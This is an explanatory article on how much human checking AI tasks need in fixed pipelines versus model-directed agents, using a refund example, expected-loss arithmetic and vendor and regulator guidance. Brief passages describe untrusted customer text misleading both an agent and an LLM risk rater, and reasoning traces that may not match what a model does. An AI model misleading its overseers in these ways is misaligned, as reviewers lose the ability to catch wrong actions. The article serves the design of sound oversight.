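# How much human oversight AI tasks need in fixed pipelines and in model-directed agents

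## Fixed pipelines, model-directed agents and the forms of human oversight

In a fixed pipeline, a programmer sets the order of the steps in code, and an AI model does the work inside some of them. In a model-directed agent, the model chooses each step as the task goes along. People who use either kind of system must decide how closely to check its work. Checking takes staff time, but too little of it lets through errors such as wrong payments and deleted files. To judge whether people should check agents closely and pipelines lightly, we first need some more terms.

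These models are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large bodies of text to produce text in reply to text. An LLM on its own can only produce text, so it cannot, for example, make a payment. Tool calling lets it request such actions. The developer gives the model a list of functions, describing what each does and what inputs it takes. When the model's reply contains a request for one of them, the developer's program runs the function and sends back the result, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI documents the same process for its models.

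This arrangement is useful for oversight because a person can intervene between the request and the action. However, Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the developer ordinarily sees those calls only after they have finished.

### Workflows and agents

If the round trip repeats until the model replies without calling a tool, the result is roughly what the industry now calls an agent. The word used to have a much looser meaning. In December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang tried to define it in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. They distinguished workflows, which run models and tools through "predefined code paths", from agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the clearer definition in a blog note with the same title. He had complained that most people who said "agent"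 assumed everyone else shared their definition.

Software companies have adopted the distinction. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, quotes it in its *Workflows and Agents* documentation, and a later LangChain guide keeps both the distinction and the accompanying patterns. Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation reduces the choice to whether the model or the developer should decide what happens next.

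OpenAI makes nearly the same distinction but uses the words differently. *A practical guide to building agents* defines a workflow as any sequence of steps that meets the user's goal, whoever picks them, and an agent as a system that uses a model to control that sequence. Because definitions of "workflow" differ, "fixed pipeline" is a less ambiguous name for a system that follows code paths set in advance. In a "model-directed agent", the model chooses its own steps and tools in a loop until it stops or is stopped.

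Schluntz and Zhang describe five patterns of workflow before they reach the agent. The patterns differ in how much the code leaves open.

| Pattern | What the code fixes | What a model settles |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | The steps and their order | The content of each step |
| Routing | The available branches | Which branch an input takes |
| Parallel calls | Which calls run, and how their outputs combine | The content of each output |
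| Orchestrator with workers | That one model delegates and then merges the results | The subtasks |
| Evaluator loop | That one model drafts and another judges | Whether the draft needs another round |
| Open agent loop | The tools on offer and any stopping conditions | Each step, and when the task is done |

The simpler pipelines are close to ordinary software. In a prompt chain, one call might write marketing copy and the next translate it, with a check in code between them. One version of parallel calls uses several prompts to check the same program for security holes. Routing gives the model some control over what happens next, but it can choose only from a preset list of options.

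The orchestrator pattern is harder to classify. One model splits a task into subtasks, assigns them to other model calls and combines the results. Schluntz and Zhang call it a workflow, but they also describe the orchestrator as determining the subtasks from the input. In a coding task, this can include determining how many files to change and what to change in each.

By June 2025, Anthropic was describing the same pattern as a system of agents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a search feature in which a lead model plans the work and starts several other models. Anthropic says it chose this design because nobody can hardcode the path in advance, the same reason the earlier post gave for using agents. The workers also differ from those in the earlier post, since each now runs its own tool loop. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) then recommended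 a similar pattern, an orchestrator with subagents, for cases where developers know the sequence of steps beforehand. Its example is a code review system that "follows a fixed pipeline".

One pattern has therefore been classified as both fixed and model-directed, which suggests that the distinction is a matter of degree. LangChain lists several amounts of control that a model can have, from choosing between two paths to choosing among many tools. Microsoft describes a spectrum from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything". Its software also lets a developer wrap a whole fixed pipeline so that an agent can call it as a single tool. Whether such a system counts as fixed or model-directed depends on which layer is being described. Asking who or what chooses a given step is usually more informative than labelling the whole system. The term "hybrid system" covers any system that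 combines the two designs or switches between them during a task.

### One refund, built twice

A customer's refund request illustrates the difference between fixed pipelines and agents, and vendors' guides use it as an example for both. Anthropic lists refund requests among the queries that a routing workflow can sort, and the appendix to the same post describes customer support, including refunds, as a natural fit for agents. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of a judgement that suits an agent.

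Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The shop has three functions. The first looks up an order, the second applies the refund rule (delivery within the last 30 days, price no higher than $100) and the third issues the refund.

If the system is built as a fixed pipeline, a model first classifies the message as a refund request and copies out the order number. Code then looks up the order, applies the rule and either pays or sends a refusal. The model acts only in the first step, and the code can't pay without applying the rule. But if the model mistakes a question about the refund policy for a request, and the order qualifies, the code will pay a refund that nobody asked for.

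In the agent version, the model receives the message, an instruction to settle refunds according to the shop's policy, and the same three functions as tools. For the cracked kettle, it will probably make the same calls in the same order. The two designs behave differently in less straightforward cases, such as when the kettle was a gift and the order is in the name of the customer's sister. The pipeline's lookup fails and the customer is refused a refund. The agent can ask for the sister's name and search again, which may help an honest customer or may pay a stranger.

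The agent can also pay without applying the rule, since only its instructions require it to apply the rule first. A developer can prevent this by moving the rule inside the payment function, which then rejects any payment the rule forbids. The model still chooses its other steps.

### Where a person can step in

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person approve, correct, stop or review what the system does. In the closest form, a person approves each action. When the refund agent requests the payment function, the program holds the request and shows a clerk the function's name and its inputs, which are the amount ($60), the customer and the order. The clerk allows or refuses the request, and the run resumes. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* shows how a developer can turn on this approval prompt with a single setting on the function.

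LangChain gives the reviewer more options: approve the call, edit its inputs, reject it with feedback or, if the tool is for asking a person a question, answer it. LangChain warns that a large edit can lead the model to reconsider and run the tool again. If a clerk reduces a refund from $60 to $30, a rerun could issue a second payment. The developer can also make the approval prompt depend on the inputs, so that, for example, refunds above $50 wait for the clerk and smaller ones go through without review.

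A checkpoint is a pause for human review at a set point in the sequence, so it suits pipelines, which have fixed places to put one. If the programmer puts a checkpoint between the rule and the payment, every refund that gets that far waits in the clerk's queue, whatever the system has produced. In Microsoft's workflow software, a step sends a request to a person and the process waits for the answer. (Microsoft also uses "checkpoint" for a saved state from which an interrupted run can resume.)

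For the refund, though, the clerk makes nearly the same decision at a checkpoint before the pipeline's payment step as at an approval prompt on the agent's payment tool. The designs differ more in what happens after the clerk refuses. The pipeline follows the branch the programmer wrote for that case, whereas the agent receives the refusal as the tool's result and chooses its next step, which could be another request to pay.

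Escalation brings a person in only when something during the task triggers it. OpenAI names two main triggers: repeated failure, and actions that are sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes, such as large refunds. The refund pipeline might escalate when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, and the agent might escalate when it has asked the customer twice and still cannot find the order. Microsoft describes a fixed fraud-detection workflow that pauses for an analyst after a high-risk assessment. The trigger is the weak point, because a wrong refund that looks ordinary won't set it off and so never reaches a person.

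A supervisor can also let the system run, watch it and interrupt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes people who let the coding agent's actions through automatically and step in when something seems unusual. The supervisor needs time to react, which a long coding task allows, but a refund pipeline might finish in two seconds, before anyone could step in.

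The remaining form of oversight is review afterwards, when a manager reads a sample of yesterday's refunds. Microsoft describes a fraud workflow that keeps an audit log of every agent call and model response, which provides the records for such a review. Reading the log comes too late to stop a payment, but it may help the shop recover one and can show that the rule needs changing.

Policy writing often reduces these arrangements to whether the human is in, on or off the loop. Roughly, someone who must approve is in the loop and someone who watches is on it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) lists this scale among the ways researchers have graded autonomy. The scale is useful but coarse, because a clerk who sees every refund and a clerk who sees only the escalated ones are both in the loop, even though their workloads are very different.

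### Oversight received and oversight needed

The architecture, autonomy and reach of these systems are easy to confuse. Architecture refers to whether code written in advance or the model at run time chooses the next step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far the developer designed the system to run without involving its user. Reach is what the system can affect through its tools, data and permissions.

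Feng and colleagues use the word "agency" for something close to reach, and they distinguish it from autonomy. Their example is a system that can call only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised, which gives it a great deal of autonomy and hardly any reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use the term "efficacy", which also depends on the environment, since the same model can have far more impact in one environment than in another. Capability, or how well the system performs, is another property, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) follows Feng and colleagues in distinguishing it from autonomy.

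In the kettle example, the pipeline that pays without human approval has more autonomy than the agent that needs a clerk's approval for each payment. A $100 cap inside the payment function limits how much either can pay.

The oversight a system needs is the least human checking that keeps the expected harm from a task at a level its owner accepts. This can differ from the oversight it receives, which is the checking people actually do. Usage records contain plenty of information about the oversight systems receive. For example, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies how much autonomy people grant agents, which can be too much or too little.

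The number of approvals doesn't measure how much oversight a task needs, partly because it depends on a setting that somebody chose. In Microsoft's tutorial, the function that requires approval on every call returns a made-up weather forecast. A developer who copied the example would log an approval for each forecast, even though skipping all the approvals would do no harm.

The number of reviews also doesn't show how much oversight a task needs when real money is at stake. Suppose the shop's clerk reviews 1,000 refunds in a month, ten of which the shop should not pay, and stops four of those ten. The clerk's catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, is 40%, and six bad refunds go out. The shop doesn't need the clerk if its owner can accept ten bad refunds a month, but it needs better checking than the clerk provides if the owner will accept no more than two. The number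 of reviews is 1,000 in both cases. To find out what the task needs, the shop would have to know how many bad refunds go out with and without the clerk, and then decide how many it will accept.

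## Arguments from design about which systems need more checking

A shop seldom has those figures before it launches a refund system, so it has to reason from the design. There is a good argument that a fixed pipeline needs less human checking than a model-directed agent. A developer can list the pipeline's paths and test each one before launch, and the owner knows in advance where a reviewer should look. An agent may take ten steps or fifty, and an early mistake can spoil every later step.

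### What a developer can check in advance

Software can already do some of this listing and testing. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads a pipeline's code and turns it into a graph, where the nodes are steps, such as model calls, tool calls and human reviews, and the edges are the possible moves between them. To check whether a refund could go out unreviewed, the program deletes the human-review nodes and searches from the start for a route that still reaches the payment tool. The checks take less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, and they cover paths that no test customer has triggered. They also find dead ends, such as when a developer adds a drafting step to an email system and forgets to connect it to the sending step.

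Xavier and colleagues tried the program on 18 pipelines, and 55% broke a rule requiring human review. They wrote the pipelines themselves to test the program, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often real pipelines lack a reviewer.

Some of this carries over to agents. If the agent's payment tool always waits for a clerk's approval, the same search would find no way to make a payment without review. But the search can't show that the agent applied the refund rule first, because only the pipeline has a graph that fixes the order of the steps.

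Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, prefer fixed graphs for a similar reason: an agent that coordinates others through free-form prompts may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition. However, their survey of bug reports shows that developers often get fixed graphs wrong too. Of 861 reports from 13 open-source frameworks, 783 described faults in a workflow's own logic. About three quarters of these faults would not be visible from the shape of the graph alone. For instance, two parallel steps may overwrite each other's results, or a request for human confirmation may fire before there is any work to confirm, so that the reviewer has nothing to review on any run. They built an analyser for such faults and tested it on 135 buggy workflows. About nine in ten of its warnings were right, and it missed about one bug in six.

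Checking the paths also reveals little about the content the model writes along the way. Xavier and colleagues exclude the content of model outputs from their program's scope. *Lean4Agent* (2026), a method for proving that the steps of a workflow fit together, explicitly assumes that a model step with suitable inputs can produce a suitable output. If the refund pipeline's model misreads a message, the pipeline issues the wrong payment through a path that passed every check.

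Powerful tools can remove the pipeline's advantage altogether. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and input, whether the agent will run a dangerous program. Their core proof uses a fixed two-step plan that runs some program on the user's input and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting the danger therefore requires predicting whether the first program will finish, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem established that no algorithm can do this for all programs. No model chooses anything in this plan, so the difficulty comes from the tool, which can run arbitrary programs. If the first program always finishes, prediction is easy because the dangerous step always follows.

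Limits on time, memory and context make the problem solvable in principle, but the general method is to simulate the run, which can take impractically long. A list of approved tools doesn't help much if one of them is a code interpreter, because a dangerous program can be passed to it as data. The theorem covers all possible agents at once, so a developer may still be able to show that one particular system with narrow tools is safe. The refund pipeline, with its three functions, is easy to analyse. It would be much harder to analyse if one of its steps ran code that the model had written, even if the order of steps stayed the same.

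### Known places for a reviewer

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that agents lack the identifiable decision points on which most oversight relies. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Approving every action would take up the time she hoped to save, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may learn too late that the agent has mishandled something confidential.

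One proposal is to move much of the oversight to before and after the agent's run. Before the run, the overseer writes down the rules, values and limits the agent must respect, and the conditions under which it must hand over to her. Afterwards, she inspects its logs and revises the rules. The idea draws on Thomas Sheridan's older account of people who supervise automated machinery. As automation increases, their useful work shifts from watching and intervening towards planning, instructing and learning from results.

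This philosophical argument concerns the form of oversight more than the amount. Writing good rules and reading logs might take the agent's owner more or less time than approving messages. The dilemma also comes largely from volume. A fixed pipeline that answers dozens of messages an hour would save her just as little time if she approved each one. An agent's tool calls also give a person discrete points at which to step in, though the owner often can't tell in advance which of them will matter.

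### Errors that compound

The argument about length assumes that each step succeeds with probability *r* and that a single failure ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *rⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 50-step task about 61%.

The formula depends only on the number of steps and the reliability of each, so a 50-step pipeline fails as often as a 50-step agent whose steps are equally reliable. The pipeline's owner knows the number of steps in advance, whereas an agent's unknown length makes the risk of a given task harder to predict. It doesn't raise the average risk, however. If each step is 99% reliable, an agent that takes 10 steps on half its tasks and 50 on the rest succeeds about 75% of the time, compared with 74% for a pipeline that always takes 30. The agent is at a disadvantage if it takes more steps than a pipeline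 would need for the same job, or if it often chooses the wrong step.

The formula also assumes that nobody repairs an error. Suppose a check after each step finds and fixes 80% of them. The failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.2%, and 50 steps succeed about 90% of the time, as often as 10 steps did without repair. A developer can build such checks into a pipeline, and an agent may retry without them, as when the refund agent asks for the sister's name and searches again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a newer model, and finds signs that the newer model is much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

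A further assumption is that errors at different steps are independent. If the model can't read one order form in a hundred and makes no other mistakes, it fails on 1% of tasks, whether they take 10 steps or 50.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the formula on nine models in more than 10,000 runs. In three of the four types of task, the experiment supplied the operations, such as a series of changes to account balances, and the model carried them out. In the fourth, the model had to follow a hidden chain by choosing what to inspect next. A curve of the formula's shape fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Success fell as tasks got longer even when the model did not choose the steps, which supports the view that length itself matters.

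Performance fell most sharply on the hidden chain. Seven of the nine models solved every two-step chain, but none solved more than a third of the sixteen-step ones. Choosing steps may add risk, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the tasks also differed in other ways. Mittal also found that models rarely recovered from an error, and that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. These rates are a poor guide to current systems because the tasks were artificial and many of the models were small or old (including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku).

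Researchers have not settled whether an agent's chance of failure stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that it does. Each agent would then have a half-life, the increase in task length that halves its success rate, with length measured in the time a human would need. A constant rate implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had found them to be a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change, and it indicated a falling rate for every model.

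Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that such curves can't settle the matter, because they compare different tasks with one another. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failure per step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance, overall success is 79% at 10 steps and 51% at 50. A constant failure rate that matched the 10-step figure would give only 32% at 50 steps. The failure rate therefore appears to fall, even though it never changes within a task, because nearly all the successes at 50 steps come from easy tasks.

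Zhao's remedy is to run the same task several times. In one release of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated runs of five frontier models suggested that the failure rate rises on average, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take humans. Knowing whether the failure rate rises would help an owner decide where to put a reviewer. If failures cluster early, it's worth checking the plan and the opening steps, but if the risk grows, long runs need a later check.

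### When a review is worth its cost

The compounding formula leaves out what a failure costs. A simple model can include it. Let *p* be the probability of a harmful error on a task, *L* the loss from that error, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *k* the cost of a review. On average a review prevents a loss of *p* × *L* × *c*, so it pays when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*.

Suppose a bicycle shop loses $400 on each wrong refund. It could use a pipeline to pay refunds, an agent to pay them, or an agent that only drafts replies for staff to finish. A bad draft wastes $5 of staff time. Each review costs $1 and catches 80% of errors. These figures and the error rates in the table are illustrative.

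| System | Error rate | Loss per error | Loss a review prevents | After the $1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund pipeline | 0.5% | $400 | $1.60 | $0.60 gain |
| Draft-only agent | 5% | $5 | $0.20 | $0.80 loss |
| Agent with the refund tool | 2% | $400 | $6.40 | $5.40 gain |

The draft-only agent is the only system that isn't worth reviewing, even though it makes the most errors. The pipeline makes the fewest, but each of its payments is still worth reviewing.

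In this example, architecture changes the error rate. The refund agent errs four times as often as the pipeline, so reviewing its work prevents four times as much loss. Reach changes the size of the loss, which is 80 times greater for a wrong refund than for a bad draft. Real systems could have quite different ratios, but losses can range from a typing mistake to an emptied bank account.

When the stakes are moderate, whether a system needs review can still depend on its architecture. At these error rates, reviewing the agent pays once a wrong refund costs more than $62.50, and reviewing the pipeline pays once it costs more than $250, so between those amounts the shop should review only the agent. The shop could also cap the refund tool at $60 and make it reject a second payment on the same order. The agent's refunds would then no longer need a reviewer, although the agent would still choose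 its own steps.

The two effects aren't completely separate. Without a limit in the tool, an agent could pay the same refund several times, while a pipeline with one payment step and no loop pays once per run, so architecture can affect the loss as well as the error rate. It can also affect the cost of review. A clerk who checks the pipeline sees the same few fields each time, but to judge the agent's request, the clerk may have to read how the agent arrived at it. If that raised the cost to $7, the review would cost more than it saved, even though the unreviewed agent would still lose an average of $8 per task. An owner who couldn't accept that loss would have to pay for the review anyway or change the system.

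The result also depends on the catch rate, and 80% may be too high. Baum and colleagues point out that people who monitor automation lose attention and get used to anomalies. Reviewing the pipeline costs more than it saves if the catch rate falls below 50%, while for the refund agent that threshold is 12.5%. The calculation also uses averages, so it suits frequent, modest losses better than a rare loss that could close the shop.

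The most important assumption is that the pipeline errs less often than the agent. This seems plausible for routine refunds, where the developer can anticipate nearly everything, but less so for tasks full of exceptions, where a fixed sequence may consistently do the wrong thing. Someone has to run both designs on a given task to know which errs less often.

### Does risk rise with the model's control?

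Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users cede control to a system. They rank systems on five levels by how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the first level, the program only displays or processes the model's output. At the second, the model picks between branches. At the third, it picks a function and the inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, which they call fully autonomous, it writes and runs new code. They oppose building fully autonomous systems and prefer semi-autonomous ones, which keep some human control.

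The scale roughly ranks systems by who chooses the steps. The refund pipeline, with its classifier, belongs on the second level and the refund agent on the fourth. If risk rises with each level, architecture should predict how much checking a system needs.

The support for this comes from reasoning rather than measurement. Mitchell and colleagues gathered product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and research, identified the values at stake, and considered how each level of model control would affect them. They conclude that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as the model gets more control. For some other values, including efficiency, they find both benefits and risks. They give sensible reasons why risk would grow, such as errors that cascade from one step to the next and harmless actions that combine into a harmful one, but they don't estimate how large these effects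 are.

Several of their examples depend at least as much on what the system can access as on whether the model controls the steps. They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, but a faulty pipeline with the same access could too. At the top of their scale, the model gains both control over the steps and the power to run almost any program, so the scale can't separate the two. Their discussion of security suggests that the power to run programs matters a great deal. They note that on the lower four levels, developers control the code that the system can access and can, for instance, block communication with outsiders. An agent that creates its own code can cause breaches that the developers didn't foresee.

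The closing example is a false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example strongly supports human verification when the stakes are enormous. But those computers ran conventional software, so it supports checking a fixed system as much as checking an agent.

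Still, systems with more control over their steps probably tend to have more reach in practice. An agent free to choose its steps is of little use with only one tool, and each extra tool gives it another way to do harm. The rule of thumb that agents need more checking may therefore work reasonably well for a typical product, even if much of the danger comes from the tools.

### Autonomy as a setting

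Mitchell and colleagues treat the model's control and the user's loss of control as two sides of the same change. Feng and colleagues separate them, since they treat autonomy as the developer's choice, and they define five levels of it by the user's role:

- As an operator, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for particular subtasks.
- As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point.
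- As a consultant, the user gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the user deals only with obstacles, credentials and consequential actions.
- As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

They illustrate all five with the same model, tools and request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI. A developer can therefore change how much oversight an agent receives without changing its capability or reach. How much oversight it needs is a separate question, for which they sketch a test called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a target, a person adds approvals in the next round, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches the target.

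The result is the least involvement with which the agent does well enough. This is close to a measure of how much oversight it needs, but the main difference is that the target counts successes instead of losses. A bad draft and a wrong $400 refund would count the same, so a tester would have to set a much stricter target for refunds.

The five roles don't depend on whether code or the model picks the next step. The owner of a pipeline that issues refunds without approval is in the observer's position, although Feng and colleagues describe the observer level as one where the agent makes all the plans.

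### Autonomy coupled to reach

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use these five roles as one axis of a two-dimensional scheme. The other axis is the system's reach, which they call agency, and it also has five levels. On the first level, a system works only with text that someone supplies. On the second, it can also use safe internal tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields. On the third, it can read outside sources but can't change them. On the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as creating a draft or a pending record. On the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or submitting a final filing.

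Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, so the refund tool belongs on the fifth level whether or not a clerk approves each payment. The shop could move it down a level by keeping every refund pending for a day before sending the money.

A developer can set a system's autonomy and reach separately, but Safin and Balta argue that each limits how much of the other is sensible. The more a system does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so it should have less reach. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can reasonably run unattended, since it can't alter any official record. Letting an agent file contracts without sign-off is much harder to justify. Safin and Balta draw curves through equally workable combinations of autonomy and reach, but the curves are qualitative, so they don't show how much review a particular system needs.

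Their reasoning fits the expected-loss model well. An error can cause a larger loss when a system has greater reach, and greater autonomy removes the reviewer who might catch it. They also say that a stronger model may make so few errors that human correction is unnecessary. In a document-classification system they describe, the designers dropped a checkpoint because accuracy had improved.

Safin and Balta call agent architecture "largely orthogonal" to autonomy and reach. They use "architecture" to mean how a system manages memory, whether it plans explicitly, and whether it consists of several specialised agents. Their claim is therefore not about who chooses the steps. For example, a refund agent with a long memory and one with none may both choose their own steps, so comparing them doesn't help in choosing between an agent and a pipeline.

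Even in their sense of the word, the claim means only that a developer can change the architecture without changing the tools or the user's role. Safin and Balta add that two systems with identical settings may perform very differently because of their internal structure. If one of them makes more harmful errors as a result, it may need a reviewer when the other doesn't.

Their advice on oversight depends on who chooses the steps, though they don't present it that way. They recommend a checkpoint when the designer knows beforehand that a step needs review, and escalation when reliability is uneven and nobody can predict where problems will occur. A pipeline can use both. An agent has fewer predictable places for a checkpoint, so its owner has to rely more on escalation and on limits built into the tools. The difference is small for refunds, since either design can pause at the payment. It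 is greater for the research leader's correspondence, where any of several dozen ordinary replies might reveal an unpublished result.

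## What published design guidance ties oversight to

Most published guidance on how closely to check AI systems comes from companies that sell models or cloud services. Guidance for developers includes Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* and Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework. The Agentic AI Lens, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), covers human review on a security page, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, and a reliability page, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*.

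Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the European Union have also addressed human oversight. IMDA issued its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is law. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the Article's current text.

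The table compares the reasons each source gives for more human control. A dash means the source doesn't treat the factor as a reason.

| Source | Architecture | Reach | Reversibility | Stakes | Task complexity | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2024) | Yes | – | – | – | Affects the choice of design | Some trust in the model |
| OpenAI | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| AWS | Affects the mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | In one design |
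| Microsoft | Affects the form of review | – | – | Sensitive actions | – | – |
| IMDA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In company cases |
| Article 14 | Perhaps, as "level of autonomy" | – | – | Yes | – | – |

Stakes are a factor in five of the six rows. Only Anthropic and IMDA clearly make the amount of checking depend on architecture, and they do so differently.

### Two ideas of the simplest design

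Anthropic advises developers to find the simplest solution that works and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. A single model call with relevant documents and examples is often enough. When it isn't, Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems with an unpredictable number of steps. Because an agent may run for many turns, the developer "must have some level of trust in its decision-making". Anthropic also recommends guardrails and extensive tests in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can't reach real customers or files.

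Anthropic's advice on workflows mentions neither the developer's trust nor the sandbox, so architecture does affect how much checking a system gets. But most of the extra checking happens before launch. A running agent can pause for a person at checkpoints or when it gets stuck, but Anthropic doesn't specify when it must, or how to tell whether the developer's trust is justified. Its evidence is its work with dozens of customer teams, the most successful of which used simple patterns. It gives no figures, and those teams may have succeeded because their tasks were simpler.

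Microsoft also tells developers to try simpler patterns first, but it considers a single agent with tools simpler than a workflow because the agent is easier to set up and debug. It recommends workflows when steps must run in a guaranteed order, such as when every document must be drafted, reviewed, revised and approved. An agent takes less code to build, which is Microsoft's measure of simplicity, while a workflow's behaviour is easier to predict, which is the other company's measure.

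Microsoft and Anthropic would probably both recommend a pipeline for refunds, since Microsoft calls it a liability to let the model choose the steps when the process has rules. On a borderline task, though, a developer following Microsoft's advice would start with an agent, while one following Anthropic's would start with a pipeline.

### Sorting actions by risk

OpenAI, AWS and IMDA tie oversight more to the action than to the design of the system that takes it. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, how reversible the change is, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger an automated check or bring in a person. By these criteria, the shop's order lookup is low-risk and its refund tool is not, whether code or a model calls them. OpenAI says its guide draws on numerous customer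 deployments, but the guide doesn't describe the ones behind this rule.

AWS advises against uniform review, warning on its security page that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy unbounded. Its security and reliability pages sort actions differently. On the security page, the baseline is that only read-only actions run without approval. A low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. On the reliability page, low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, an operator is kept informed of medium-risk ones, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval.

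The refund agent would have to wait for a reviewer before adding a note to a customer's record under the first scheme, but not the second. Neither page cites a study, so a developer has little basis for choosing between the schemes.

AWS explains why an action's final risk rating should come from fixed rules. The same untrusted text could mislead both the agent and a language model that rates the agent's actions. For example, a customer's message might lead both models to treat a $5,000 refund as routine. A rule based only on the amount would still send the refund to a person.

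A reviewer may also approve a type of action once and let later matching actions through. AWS accepts this for routine work but opposes blanket approvals for every future action of a type. It wants each standing approval to cover one specific command, resource or form of input. When no reviewer responds in time, the system should normally block the action.

IMDA recommends human approval before an agent takes high-stakes or irreversible actions or behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase size. IMDA calls all of these "checkpoints", although a pause triggered only by unusual behaviour is closer to an escalation.

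One of its case studies is Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, which can read files without approval but needs it to edit them, run commands or fetch web pages. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, whereas approval for a command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, though this safeguard depends on how well it recognises suspicious commands.

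AWS and IMDA also differ over what the reviewer should see. AWS wants the reviewer to see the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action, the data sources and the likely consequences. IMDA prefers short requests that make the risk clear. It also warns, citing research by Anthropic, that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it does. A clerk who reads a plausible but misleading explanation could approve a refund she would have questioned if she had seen only the order details.

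### Holding agents to set procedures

IMDA's framework treats risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Reversibility, the range of possible actions and the domain's tolerance for error affect severity. Task complexity, exposure to untrusted data and autonomy affect likelihood. IMDA describes autonomy as whether the agent can define the entire workflow or must follow a set procedure, which is close to the distinction between a model-directed agent and a fixed pipeline. The framework therefore resembles the expected-loss model, where architecture mainly changes the error rate and reach changes the loss. But IMDA cites no measurement of how much more often an agent errs when it sets its own steps.

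For process-driven tasks, IMDA advises organisations to define standard operating procedures so that the agent isn't free to choose every step. It cites the example of Grab, a Southeast Asian technology company that has built agents around such procedures. A developer can write the procedure into the agent's instructions or build it into the workflow's code. In its risk table, IMDA treats an agent instructed to follow a procedure as less autonomous, but in its later advice on technical controls, it says that building the sequence into the workflow is more robust than relying on instructions alone.

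The framework recommends extra monitoring or human review where limits are less reliable. On this view, a refund agent that has the refund rule only in its instructions needs more checking than a pipeline whose code enforces the rule. Of all this guidance, IMDA's advice links the amount of human review most directly to architecture. However, the deciding factor is how firmly the system enforces its limits, and a refund rule built into the payment tool binds an agent as firmly as it binds a pipeline.

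High-stakes work still needs a reviewer even when the procedure is fixed. In another of IMDA's cases, Bank of Singapore, an OCBC subsidiary, uses agents to draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth. The agents do narrow tasks, such as extracting figures, and start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. Staff still check the agents' assessment of the financial documents and approve the final memo.

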